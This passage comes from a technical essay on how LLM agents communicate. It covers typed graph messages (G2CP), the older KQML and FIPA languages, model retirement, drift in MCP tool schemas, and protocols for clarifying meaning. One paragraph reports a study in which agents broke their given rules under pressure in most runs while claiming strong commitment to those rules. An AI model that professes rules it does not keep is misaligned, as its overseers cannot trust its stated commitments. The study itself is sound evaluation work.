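| "the main pump" | `P-101`, 0.91 | `P-102`, 0.90 | Links to P-101, despite the near tie |
| "that whining sound" | `bearing_noise`, 0.79 | `fan_noise`, 0.77 | No link, so the phrase drops out |

In the second row, every later message refers precisely to P-101, which may be the wrong pump. The message contains neither the original words nor the score, so the receiver cannot tell there was any doubt. An agent that read "the main pump" in free text could have asked which one. In the third row, the published procedure continues with only the phrases that matched, and a search based on half the symptoms looks the same as a complete one.

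Linking a phrase to an identifier once still has an advantage over having each agent interpret it. Suppose that an agent identifies the right pump 95 per cent of the time. If three agents in a chain each interpret the phrase, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 per cent of the time. If the first agent fixes the identifier and the others reuse it, the figure stays at 95 per cent. A person can also trace a wrong identification to the first agent.

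It is less clear how much the models do after that first message. In the conference paper, they work only at the system's boundary, reading the user's question and writing the answer. But the prompts in the longer paper instruct the diagnostic agent to analyse subgraphs, rank faults and decide whether to consult another agent. If a model does that work, it also uses its judgement to choose the third message in the pressure-drop exchange.

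The other theorems have similar limits. According to the completeness theorem, G2CP can express any query that graph traversal and retrieval can answer. The proof combines several traversals by taking the union of their results. One test question asks which faults affect both circuits HC-3 and HC-7. A union gives the faults that affect either circuit, and G2CP has no operation for keeping only the shared ones, so an agent has to compare the results itself.

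The non-hallucination theorem covers any claim that comes with a record of the messages behind it. Either the graph supports the claim, or someone who replays the messages can detect that it doesn't. This helps an auditor, but a claim can match the graph and still be false about the machine. The auditor also has to interpret the final answer, which is prose, before comparing it with the graph's nodes and edges.

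### The experiment

Ben Khaled and Monticolo tested G2CP on a synthetic knowledge base for a hydraulic press, with 1,247 nodes and 3,892 edges. Two engineers extracted 89 components and 45 types of fault from a 312-page manual. The researchers then generated 200 work orders modelled on real ones and used software to propose more than 1,200 further edges from them. The software created an `indicates` edge, for example, if a fault and a symptom appeared together in over 60 per cent of the relevant orders. Three technicians checked the result, corrected 127 errors and added 89 missing edges.

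Four systems answered 500 synthetic questions about the press: agents that wrote to each other in free text, agents that exchanged JSON objects, a single agent, and G2CP.

| | Free text | JSON | One agent | G2CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 67% | 74% | 71% | 90% |
| Tokens per question | 2,847 | 2,134 | 1,456 | 768 |
| Claims without support in the graph | 23% | 18% | 14% | 2% |
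| Failures due to miscommunication between agents | 31% | 19% | 0% | 0% |

On simple factual questions, G2CP scored 93 per cent and free text scored 89. The gap was widest on questions about relations between several things, where G2CP scored 88 per cent and free text scored 52. The single agent beat the free-text team, which suggests that dividing the work among agents did more harm than good when they wrote in prose. The conference paper attributes the remaining 2 per cent of unsupported claims to errors in entity linking.

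The last row of the table is the closest thing here to a count of misreadings, and by that count they explain less than half of the improvement. The free-text team failed on 33 per cent of questions, and miscommunication caused 31 per cent of those failures, or about 10 per cent of all questions. If the team had answered those questions correctly, its accuracy would have been about 77 per cent. The other 13 points of G2CP's lead must have come from something else.

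Part of the difference in results probably came from the way the agents searched. Ben Khaled and Monticolo describe the message format as the only difference between the systems, but in the free-text and JSON teams each agent's model wrote its own database queries, while G2CP took its edge types from a fixed table. The prompts also differ. G2CP's procedural agent is told always to include safety protocols, but its free-text counterpart is not, and the paper lists missing safety steps among the free-text failures. A fairer comparison would give the free-text team the same entity linking, search table and instructions as G2CP.

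The researchers also removed one feature of G2CP at a time:

| Version of G2CP | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90% | 768 |
| Without a fixed return format | 85% | 945 |
| Without explicit node identifiers | 82% | 891 |
| Without context tracking | 81% | 812 |
| Without limits on edge types | 78% | 823 |
| Without a limit on search depth | 74% | 1,234 |

Removing the identifiers, which fix what a message refers to, lowered performance by 8 points. Removing the depth limit lowered it by 16, because agents then searched as far as they could and retrieved irrelevant material. MASBench left open whether structured messages help by making references clearer or by reducing how much agents read. Both seem to matter here, and limiting what agents retrieve seems to matter more.

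The exact figures need some caution because the two papers describe different experiments but report the same figures for all four systems on accuracy, tokens, unsupported claims and miscommunication. The conference paper uses a graph of 367 nodes and 538 edges, measures accuracy as an F-measure instead of exact matches, and names GPT-4 as the only model. The longer paper uses the larger graph, with GPT-4 to interpret questions and Llama 3 70B to write answers. The token counts are also hard to interpret, because the longer paper says it counts only messages between agents, which would give the single agent zero tokens, not 1,456.

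Both models are old, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. Current models understand prose much better, so a free-text team would probably make fewer mistakes today, and G2CP's lead might shrink. But they would also be better at picking out entities and choosing a search, which would help G2CP. The results are good evidence about teams built on models of that generation. The benefit of an identifier that software can check does not depend on the model in the same way.

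### Three wrong diagnoses

The researchers also collected 25 real cases from the maintenance logs of a hydraulics manufacturer and a car-parts supplier, and built a graph for each company. They excluded four cases because too few of the technicians agreed on the right answer, which may have removed some of the most ambiguous ones. G2CP correctly diagnosed 18 of the other 21 cases, and the free-text team correctly diagnosed 11. (The conference paper gives 19 for G2CP.) G2CP fully resolved 15 cases, and the free-text team fully resolved 7. The sample is small, but these logs were messier than the synthetic questions. About two thirds of the original 25 cases had missing sensor data or ambiguous symptoms, and technicians used colloquial terms.

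In one of the three failures, somebody had modified a component and the new version was not in the graph, so no typed message could refer to it. An agent writing free text could have described it. In another, the technician had reported "intermittent noise", which was too vague to link reliably to one symptom. In the third, the machine had failed in a way that nobody had recorded, so the graph had no path from the symptoms to the right fault.

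None of these was a misreading between agents. The noise was an interpretation problem that arose before any agent sent a message, and the other two came from gaps in the graph. This fits the synthetic results, in which miscommunication between agents disappeared but some linking errors remained.

Ben Khaled and Monticolo estimate that building a graph for a new domain, which filling such gaps requires, takes 200 to 500 hours. LLMs can speed this up, but they can still take hours. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a test in which GPT-4 took 281 minutes to index a million tokens of text. Experts would also have to check the result, as the technicians did for the hydraulic press.

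### Earlier graph messages and shared workspaces

FIPA's members had already considered putting graphs inside messages. RDF, the Resource Description Framework, is a web standard that records each statement as a subject, a property and a value, and many such statements form a graph. In October 1998, an engineer at Alcatel asked other RDF developers for help using it as a content language. *RDF Vocabularies as Content Language Within FIPA ACL* (Bauwens, 1998) explained that FIPA required content to express statements, objects and actions. RDF could express the first two but not actions, so it was unclear what a `request` would contain.

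FIPA (2000) published an RDF content language as an experimental specification and revised it a year later. The Agentcities partners considered DAML+OIL, an ontology language that builds on RDF, when they chose their content languages. Botelho, Willmott and colleagues (2002) found in *Review of Content Languages Suitable for Agent-Agent Communication* that DAML+OIL could state facts about classes and things, but that all its statements were propositions. Agentcities decided to use KIF, FIPA's SL or both.

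G2CP solves this problem by allowing only actions on the graph. An agent can ask another to search or change the graph, but it cannot ask for a bolt to be tightened unless other software monitors the graph and treats a new edge as a work order.

Ben Khaled and Monticolo consider their design closest to the blackboard systems of the 1980s. *ARIADNE* (2026) describes a blackboard as a structured workspace where agents leave hypotheses, constraints and partial results for each other instead of communicating directly. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) revives the idea for LLM agents. A controlling agent selects which agent acts next, and that agent reads the whole board as its prompt and writes its output back. These agents all see the same text, but each has to interpret it. In G2CP, an agent receives only the part of the graph that a search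 returns, with the identifiers attached.

Many other LLM systems use graphs for different purposes. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) separates graphs that agents work on from graphs of dependencies between steps and graphs of who communicates with whom. In *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), for example, the nodes are steps in a scientific program. When a step involves a language model, one call produces a result of a declared type and the choice of the next step, and software validates both. This prevents malformed results, but a type such as "number" does not specify which pump the number describes. A graph of who communicates with whom does not constrain what the messages contain.

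### Booking a room with a graph

The hotel booking from the start of this history shows what typed graph messages would secure. Suppose that the traveller's assistant and the hotel shared a graph, and the assistant sent this invented message:

```
UPDATE  ADD_EDGE { from: Guest:17,  to: Room:204,  type: booked,
                   arrive: 2026-05-04,  leave: 2026-05-06 }
```

A parser rejects a malformed message before it is acted on, so the syntax is secure. The communicative act is also much clearer than in FIPA-ACL, where the hotel's agent could mistake a `request` for an enquiry about prices. Here an order changes the graph, while an enquiry only searches it.

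The graph removes some of the doubt about what the message refers to. The date can no longer be misread as the fifth of April, and if the assistant linked the traveller's word "double" to the right kind of room, the room's record can show whether it has one bed or two. The agents also need to agree on what the edge types mean. Ben Khaled and Monticolo use `priced_at` as an example of a relation, and two agents that follow it from the same room will find the same price but may still disagree about whether it includes tax. In the hydraulic press graph, some `indicates` edges came from a count of how often two things occurred together, but a technician might read them as an engineer's judgement about causes.

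G2CP commits the hotel's agent to apply a valid update, but does not specify whether `booked` means a provisional hold or a sale. An assistant that sent the same update to three hotels could still leave the traveller paying for three rooms if each hotel treated it as a sale.

The assistant and the hotel would also need a shared graph. Ben Khaled and Monticolo write that G2CP "sidesteps" the problem of differing ontologies, because all its agents use a single graph in which experts have already settled what each node stands for. This condition is reasonable within one company, and the experiment suggests that meeting it can be worthwhile. Ben Khaled and Monticolo leave the use of G2CP across organisations, which was the purpose of the older languages, to future work.

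## What breaks when a developer changes the model or the vocabulary?

The determinism theorem of Ben Khaled and Monticolo covers an operation on a fixed graph. In a working system, both the graph and the models that choose the operations change. Replacing the model behind an unchanged message format can alter what a valid message does, and so can changing the vocabulary while keeping the same model.

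A KQML or FIPA agent behaved differently only after someone changed its code or data. If a hotel's handler treated a `request` as an enquiry, it did so every time until a developer fixed the mistake, and the fix could be permanent. An LLM agent also depends on a model that another company usually runs and will eventually withdraw.

### Forced upgrades

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a commercial question-answering system whose developers had to replace its model roughly every 12 months. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After correction for false matches, 82 per cent of these changes came after the model was shut down. The true share is probably lower, because the search terms included error messages such as "model_not_found", which over-represented applications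 that had broken.

Most of the breakdowns were obvious, but about 8 per cent of the genuine migrations involved a silent failure. In one application, the error-handling code hid the missing model by labelling every dog a golden retriever.

In 93 per cent of cases, developers made the repair just by replacing the model's name in the code. Only 4.5 per cent of their notes mentioned tests for comparing the old and new models' answers. Most developers probably assumed that the new model would do the same job in the same way.

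### The same request to a new model

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested this assumption by changing only the model's name in requests to OpenAI. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. Between 12 and 24 per cent of questions changed, depending on the test and the pair of models, and every comparison included both improvements and declines. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3 per cent of those questions.

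The move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the same score by 3.9 points when the scoring software was strict about format, but by only 0.04 points when it ignored superficial formatting differences. A program that parses replies strictly would therefore have rejected more of Sol's replies, although their content was hardly worse. Constrained decoding would prevent many such rejections, but a new model could still choose a different value for a field.

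Rules in a prompt may also work differently after a change of model. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same persona, memories and rules, then put them in workplace scenarios where someone pressed them to break a rule. Gemma complied in 97.1 per cent of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5 per cent and GLM in 93.8 per cent. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM was not statistically significant, and the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek was only just significant.

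A developer could not have found these small differences by asking the models, because the output of all three expressed a strong commitment to the rules before every scenario. The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no clear effect on the other two. A hotel that instructs its agent never to confirm a booking without a deposit would need to test how the new model responds to an insistent customer.

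### What a new model inherits

A new model often has to work from records that the old one wrote. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each record 48 invented histories. The models wrote either free notes or entries in a graph with a fixed schema. Each model then answered questions from its own records and from the other's:

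| Record | Model that reads it | Accuracy with its own record | Accuracy with the other model's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Graph | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Graph | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With free-form notes, the choice of writing model mattered a great deal, mainly because the notes left out different amounts of evidence rather than because readers misread them. In a preliminary test, Llama's notes kept 64.5 per cent of the necessary evidence and Qwen's kept 85.6 per cent. Rewriting notes in the reader's own style did not help.

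With the graph, it made almost no difference which model had filled it in. This is good evidence for typed messages, although Goyal and Ray had designed the schema to fit the facts in their histories, and a company's schema may not fit its own facts as well. Qwen still scored 14 points higher than Llama when reading the same graph, so a fixed schema does not guarantee that a new model will use the same facts equally well.

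An old model's conversation history can also change how its replacement works. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through series of shopping, travel and search tasks. On the shopping tasks, when a larger Qwen model continued from a smaller one's history, it mentioned checking its work almost as rarely as the smaller model had. Stronger models generally did worse with a weaker model's history than with their own, even when both histories contained the same successes and failures.

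*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in programming tasks. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one halfway through a task with the full record, it recovered less than half of the quality gap between them. It did better when it received the edited code without the record. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, removing the record made the results worse. A developer who tests a new model only on fresh conversations would miss these effects.

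### A swap between two agents

Teams that mix models offer some indirect evidence about communication. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams with teams whose agents all ran on the same model. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though most did slightly better on the basic tasks.

Other studies found advantages in mixing models. Two agents that reason alike can block each other by repeatedly making the same choice, and in *Theory of Scene* (2026) a capable partner from another model family helped break such deadlocks. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimated that debating teams had a higher performance ceiling when their members ran on different models. In *Consilience* (2026), moving the same four models to different positions in the team could change the results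 materially. The outcome evidently depends on the task and on which model has which role, so none of these studies shows whether agents misread each other more when their models differ.

No study yet isolates the effect of replacing one agent's model when agents exchange text or typed messages. The closest is *LatBridge* (2026), which replaces one agent's model in a team whose agents instead exchange their models' internal numerical states.

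A suitable experiment would start from meanings that people had written down in advance. For a hotel booking, these would include the act, the room, the nights and what the customer owes. An old and a new model would each express the meanings in the same schema, and each would then interpret both sets of messages. The results might look like this, with invented rates of misreading:

| | Old model reads | New model reads |
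|---|---|---|
| Old model writes | 4% | 7% |
| New model writes | 6% | 3% |

In this example, the new model understands itself better than the old one did, but a half-upgraded pair does worse than either. The cost of the mismatch is the average for the mixed pairs minus the average for the matched pairs:

```
(7 + 6)/2 - (4 + 3)/2 = 3 percentage points
```

Repeating each pairing would show how much of this was chance, and running the experiment with free text, JSON and graph messages would show whether any of these formats reduces the mismatch. The answer would matter most for agents from different companies, because two companies will rarely upgrade all their agents on the same day, as one company can.

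### A phrase that loses its node

Typed graph messages have another model behind them, the text encoder that computes the embeddings. G2CP's threshold of 0.85 for linking a phrase to a node applies to that encoder's scores. Suppose that a technician reports, "The press is juddering and the oil is hot," just after a developer has installed a new encoder. All the numbers in this example are invented:

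| Phrase | Closest node | Old encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "juddering" | `vibration` | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| "the oil is hot" | `oil_hot` | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The new encoder still ranks `vibration` first for "juddering", but its score is now below the threshold, so the link vanishes. The search then starts from the hot oil alone. The graph contains these relations, with their weights:

```
vibration  -[indicates, 0.9]->  bearing_wear
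oil_hot    -[indicates, 0.6]->  bearing_wear
oil_hot    -[indicates, 0.8]->  blocked_cooler
```

Suppose the diagnostic agent ranks faults by adding the weights. With both symptoms, bearing wear scores 1.5 and a blocked cooler scores 0.8. With only the hot oil, bearing wear scores 0.6 and the blocked cooler ranks first. The technician cleans the cooler while the bearing continues to wear, although every message was valid and the graph supports the answer.

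Lowering the threshold to 0.82 would restore this link, but it could also create wrong links for other phrases. To choose a new threshold, the developer needs a list of phrases whose correct nodes are known.

The developer must also recompute the embeddings of all the nodes, since scores that compare one encoder's numbers with another's are unreliable. In Goyal and Ray's test, upgrading the encoder and recomputing every embedding raised accuracy by 11.90 points, while recomputing only half of them raised it by 4.96 points. The software reported no error with the mixed index, because both versions of the encoder produced lists of 1,024 numbers.

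### Changes that a schema checker misses

When the vocabulary changes, a schema checker still catches missing fields and wrong types. It also rejects old messages that contain a field the designers have removed, if the schema forbids unknown fields.

Other changes leave old messages valid:

| Change | What happens to an old message |
|---|---|
| `temperature` changes from Celsius to Fahrenheit | The checker accepts the number, which now means something else |
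| `available` used to include rooms on provisional hold and now excludes them | The same search finds fewer rooms |
| The designers split `double` into `one-double-bed` and `two-beds`, and keep `double` for rooms nobody has sorted | A search for `double` misses the sorted rooms |
| A missing `private` field used to mean "public" and now means "private" | The same message has a different effect |

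*SchemaCaps* (2026) calls a change to a tool's schema compatible if every old call stays valid. Preserving what the calls mean requires a second condition:

```
Compatible schema:   every message valid before is valid now.
Preserved meaning:   every message valid before
                     also means now what it meant before.
```

Software can check the first condition from the two schemas, but the second also depends on definitions and on the code that acts on the message.

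The last row of the table comes from GitHub's MCP server, which Kim and Kang (2026) examined in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*. The server can create a repository from just a name. Version 1.3 makes the repository public by default, and version 1.4 makes it private. Suppose a model is trying to create a private repository, reads the description from version 1.4, and correctly leaves out the `private` field. If the operator goes back to version 1.3 while the call is waiting for a person's approval, the repository will be public. The call passes the schema check in both versions.

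### How often deployed tools change

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6 per cent, the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or the destination behind it changed. Some of these changes may only have improved the wording.

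Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days. About 11.9 per cent of entries changed within 30 days, but only 3.3 per cent changed their description. Three quarters of the servers observed often enough never changed. These figures are lower than Kraishan's partly because they cover a month and include servers that had published only one version.

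The registry does not record tool definitions, so neither study could cover changes to the tools themselves. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and removed or replaced another 22.1 per cent.

In one test, an LLM made realistic changes to 123 servers, and agents attempted the same 201 tasks before and after. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 7.15 to 6.77. One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original tool accepted city names, and the agent used them to find all the trains. The new description, which no schema checker would have flagged, still allowed names but mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up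 codes, searched between only two stations and missed the other trains.

These results probably exaggerate the harm. Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that could be solved with the original tools, so almost any change was more likely to hurt than to help. Agents also scored lower with older versions of real servers than with newer ones. Liu and colleagues took this as confirmation, but it suggests that tasks suit the version they were written for, not that updates do damage.

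The scores also show an advantage over the agents of the 1990s. A FIPA agent with a handwritten call to a deleted service would have stopped working until a programmer rewrote the call. GPT-5.4 read the new descriptions and still completed much of the work. This flexibility also means that editing a sentence of documentation can now change what an agent does.

### A relation that splits in two

Suppose that the designers of a maintenance graph decide that `addressed_by` is too vague, because it covers both emergency fixes and lasting repairs. They add the relations `temporarily_addressed_by` and `permanently_addressed_by`, and move each existing edge once a technician has sorted it. They keep `addressed_by` for the rest so that old messages stay valid. For a worn seal, the graph might contain these invented numbers of repairs:

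| Relation | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| `addressed_by` | 5 | 1 |
| `temporarily_addressed_by` | – | 2 |
| `permanently_addressed_by` | – | 2 |

An agent that nobody has updated sends the same message as before:

```
TRAVERSE FROM {Fault:seal_wear} VIA {addressed_by} FOR 1 RETURN SUBGRAPH
```

It used to receive five repairs and now receives one. A single repair looks like a complete answer, whereas an empty result might have made somebody suspicious. G2CP's own checks don't catch the missing repairs either. The one returned repair is in the graph, so the reply satisfies the commitment behind `INFORM`, and anyone who reruns the search on the new graph gets the same result.

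The old languages had this weakness too. A KQML program that searched for `addressed_by` would have missed the same four repairs, even if its `:ontology` field named the right ontology.

### What versions, pins and rules leave open

Adding a version identifier to each message would at least show when two agents use different vocabularies, but MCP does not do this for tools. Kim and Kang point out that the client and server agree on a protocol version, while an ordinary call contains only the tool's name and arguments. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) reports that the specification lets servers support old and new protocol versions side by side and sets no date for retiring the old ones, so old versions can stay in use indefinitely.

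A hash, a short code computed from a text, can show that the text has changed. Bharti recommends one for registry descriptions, so that anyone who has audited a server knows when to audit it again. But it cannot show a change in the code behind the description. Kim and Kang found two releases of a Git server with the same relevant description. The older one treated a certain argument as a command option and created a file, while the newer one rejected it. An identifier for a whole LLM agent would also have to cover its model, prompt and encoder. Even then, it would show only that something had changed, not whether the change affected a particular message.

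A developer can postpone the change by pinning the model, which means specifying one exact version. According to Kim, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely, which restores some of the stability of a KQML agent. But the company cannot stop its suppliers and customers from changing their models.

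Pinning a tool can also block harmless work. Kim and Kang compared policies for six calls that were waiting when the server's version changed. Under the new version, three would still have created private repositories and three would have created public ones. Exact pinning stopped all six, and approving the new version for every call let all six through. Their own system, which needs a reviewed profile of the tool's effects, checked what the new version would do with each call's arguments and let only the three private ones through. A simpler precaution for this tool is to write `private: true` in every call, which had the same effect in both versions.

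Semantic versioning gives each release a number such as 2.4.1. Developers raise the first part for a change that breaks old uses, the second for a compatible addition and the third for a small correction. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends raising the first part for breaking changes to a tool's schema and keeping the old schema available while clients move. But the number is reliable only if the developer correctly judges which changes are breaking. GitHub's change from public to private came between versions 1.3 and 1.4, which under this scheme would indicate a compatible addition.

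A stricter rule is never to give an existing name a new meaning. In the maintenance graph, the designers could keep `addressed_by` for all repairs and declare the two new relations to be special cases of it. Old searches would again return all five repairs if the software also matched the special cases. G2CP is defined to match only the exact types in a message, so a developer would have to add this feature. This works because every temporary or permanent repair is still a repair. It would not help with a change of unit, which would need a new field such as `temperature_fahrenheit`.

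### Testing meaning and keeping old records

Developers can also write regression tests, which rerun known cases after every change. For the maintenance graph, one test could check that "juddering" links to `vibration`, and another that a search for repairs to a worn seal returns all five. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio used a set of test tasks to find and repair prompts that failed under a new model. Tursio's first migration had taken a couple of months, and this method shortened the work to a couple of weeks.

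Each test needs several runs, because a model's answers vary. Xu and Wu cite an earlier experiment on small open-weight models in which a single run per question missed 42 per cent of the real changes and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the questions that had not changed. The tests also cover only meanings that somebody thought to write down. If another company makes the change, a developer will not know to run the tests unless that company announces it.

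Messages and records from before the change also need attention. Someone has to sort the old `addressed_by` edges by deciding which repairs were temporary, because the edges do not contain that information. Goyal and Ray found the same limit when they tried to repair free notes for a new model. Using only the notes, they never restored 90 per cent of the accuracy the new model achieved with its own. With the original histories, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama never did, because it ran out of space before it finished. Rebuilding the graph records worked in at least 91 of 96 cases and took almost no extra resources. Keeping the originals is therefore useful, though it means storing private information for longer.

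Auditors also need the graph as it stood when an agent sent a message, so that they can judge the message fairly. Suppose an agent truthfully reported five repairs in March, and the designers split the relation in June. An auditor who repeats the March search on the June graph finds one repair and may conclude that the agent invented the other four.

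## Can agents settle what they mean while they talk?

Pinned versions and regression tests only help with misunderstandings that a developer foresaw. People deal with many of the rest by asking what the other person meant. KQML and FIPA-ACL let agents do this in a limited way, through special replies to messages they could not understand.

### Replying to a message that makes no sense

A KQML agent sends `error` when it does not comprehend a message. *A proposal for a new KQML specification* lists three possible causes: a badly formed message, a wrong value in one of its fields, and a breach of the rules for conversations. In the earlier exchange about IBM's share price, joe's program could respond to stock-server's `tell` as follows:

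| What the `tell` contains | What joe's program can do |
|---|---|
| No `:in-reply-to` label | Send `error`, because the message is incomplete |
| A label that joe never used | Send `error`, because joe asked no such question |
| `(VOLUME IBM 9000)` | Send `error`, because joe asked for a price |
| `(PRICE IBM 14)`, where 14 is yesterday's price | Nothing, because the reply looks correct |

The `error` message has no content field, so stock-server would learn that its reply was faulty but not why. The other special reply, `sorry`, means the agent understood the message and found nothing wrong with it, but has no answer.

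Under Labrou and Finin's semantics for KQML, a message has its stated effects unless the receiver sends `error` or `sorry`. Joe sends neither in the last row, so the exchange counts as a success. Labrou and Finin treated a message as processed once a program had passed it to the code that handles its performative, but did not guarantee that this code did the right thing.

FIPA's `not-understood` is more informative. It returns the message in question with a reason, as in this simplified version of an example from the FIPA (2002) library of communicative acts:

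```
(not-understood
   :sender    i
   :receiver  j
   :content   ((the query from j, with :ontology www)
               (unknown (ontology "www"))))
```

An agent can also reply with FIPA's `not-understood` when it receives an act it was not built to handle or a message that does not fit the current protocol. The reply means that "nothing has been done as a result of the message", so the sender can safely try again. But FIPA could not guarantee that the sender would understand the reason given. In FIPA's example, agent j has to know what `unknown` means to understand why its message failed.

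All these replies depend on the receiver noticing a problem, which the hotel's agent that took an order for an enquiry never did.

### Exchanging definitions

In the 2000s, some researchers tried to let agents resolve differences in vocabulary without a central ontology agent. Bailin and Truszkowski (2002) described a protocol for agents whose ontologies differ in *Ontology negotiation between intelligent information agents*. They demonstrated it on two large scientific archives, NASA's Global Change Master Directory and the Wind and Sea Index of the US ocean agency NOAA. They acknowledged that it still needed testing on many archives that nobody had selected beforehand.

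van Diggelen (2007), in *The ANEMONE system*, proposed that agents start talking with the ontologies they have and exchange definitions only when the protocol detects that communication is ineffective. The aim was to build the smallest common ontology that would let enough information through correctly. For instance, a traveller's assistant might ask a directory for a `guesthouse`, a class that the directory lacks. The assistant could then send the part of its ontology that defines a guesthouse as a hotel with fewer than ten rooms, and the directory could search for one.

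Asking for a definition helps when an agent does not recognise a term. It would not have helped with the two hotels that disagreed about tax, because both agents would have recognised `price` and neither would have asked what it meant.

### What LLM agents can do instead

LLM agents begin with far more in common. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues observe in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024) that models trained on massive amounts of text seem to come to understand many concepts regardless of their architecture. If two companies' models learned from much the same books and websites, they share a vocabulary larger than any ontology's before they exchange a message, much as the two anatomy ontologies shared established names.

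A hotel's language model can work out that "half board" includes dinner even if nobody at the hotel has defined the term. It can also ask a question that no programmer prepared and write code to convert one company's format into another's. A FIPA agent could do these things only if a programmer had built in the ability.

The argument from shared training is weaker for terms that people use in several ways. The web contains prices with and without tax, and dates with the day first and with the month first. A model learns both conventions, but it cannot learn from its training which one a particular hotel follows. Even two models that assume the same convention by default can get the price wrong if the hotel's database uses a different one.

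A FIPA agent that met an unknown term would reject the message, which was inconvenient but safe. An LLM has learned so many uses of words that it can nearly always find a plausible reading, so it may guess instead. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an instruction to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask whether the customer meant the one in Illinois or the one in Massachusetts, but an LLM agent may choose without asking. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) adds that the same prompt can produce different responses, so the same agent might ask about Springfield one time and guess the next.

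### Cisco's semantic layer

Researchers at Cisco have proposed making agents check what a request means before they act on it. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent asked for a flight to New York "next Tuesday". The agent can guess the airport and date, ask, or refuse. Current protocols leave that choice to the agent's model.

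Their design adds two layers above HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic. The lower layer standardises the structure of messages and a set of communicative acts, including FIPA's `request`, `agree`, `refuse` and `inform`. The upper layer deals with meaning, in three steps:

1. The agents agree on a shared context, which is a versioned schema of the concepts, tasks and fields they will use, and lock it.
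2. Software checks the content of every outgoing and incoming message against this context.
3. If a field is missing or unclear, the agent queries it before carrying out the task.

A context for flights might look like this invented example:

```
task: book_flight     version: 2
   destination   airport code      candidates: JFK, LGA, EWR
   date          year-month-day    required
   passenger     full name         required
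```

A message that gives the destination as "New York" fails the check because the field needs one of three airport codes. The agent then has to ask which airport the traveller wants.

Fleming and colleagues tested the layer on two tasks. AmbigNQ is a collection of questions, many of which have several reasonable readings. A question of this kind would be who won the World Cup in 2019, since cricket, rugby and women's football each held one that year. The other task was booking flights from incomplete requests. There are two sets of results for each task, and these are the scores on the ambiguous items:

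| Task | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 35% and 25% | 52% and 38% |
| Flight booking | 0% and 16% | 72% and 88% |

Most of the improvement in the flight results came from asking questions at all, rather than from the schema. Agents that could ask questions in ordinary prose, with no shared context, already scored 67 and 75 per cent. The need for a question was obvious, because it is hard to book a flight without a date.

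On AmbigNQ, an agent that was free to ask for clarification seldom did. It averaged 1.10 model calls per ambiguous question. An answer takes at least one call and a clarification takes more, so the agent asked about at most roughly one question in ten. This supports the worry that agents guess instead of asking. A model that can ask a good question may still not recognize when one is needed.

Removing the lists of candidate values from the schema lowered the scores on AmbigNQ but not on flight booking. A likely reason is that a flight request with no date leaves an empty field, which software can detect without a list. The question about the World Cup is a complete sentence, so software can detect that it has several answers only if it has a list of possible competitions. Whoever writes that list has to know the possible readings in advance, which is a smaller version of the old problem of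 writing an ontology.

The experiment also made clarification easier than it would be in practice. An oracle, a program that knew the intended meaning, answered every query. A real customer may be unavailable, and another company's agent may misunderstand the question. Wrong answers can do more harm than no answer, as happened with the unreliable simulated expert in the ontology matching tests. Each result comes from a single run. The gains on flight booking are probably too large to be chance, but the exact size of the smaller gains on AmbigNQ is uncertain.

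Even with the layer, a model can confidently fill in the wrong value. If `04-05` means 4 May but the model reads it as 5 April and writes `2026-04-05`, the date is in the right format, so no query follows.

### Agora

In Cisco's design, agents agree on a schema. Agora, a protocol by Marro and colleagues, goes further by letting agents write one together. They can start in ordinary language, negotiate a format if they expect to repeat the exchange, and then use code for routine work.

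The agreed format goes into a protocol document, a plain-text description with everything an agent needs to take part. A hash of its text serves as its name, so no central registry is necessary. Each later message has three fields:

```
protocolHash:     the hash of the document, or null for ordinary language
protocolSources:  where to download the document
body:             the message itself
```

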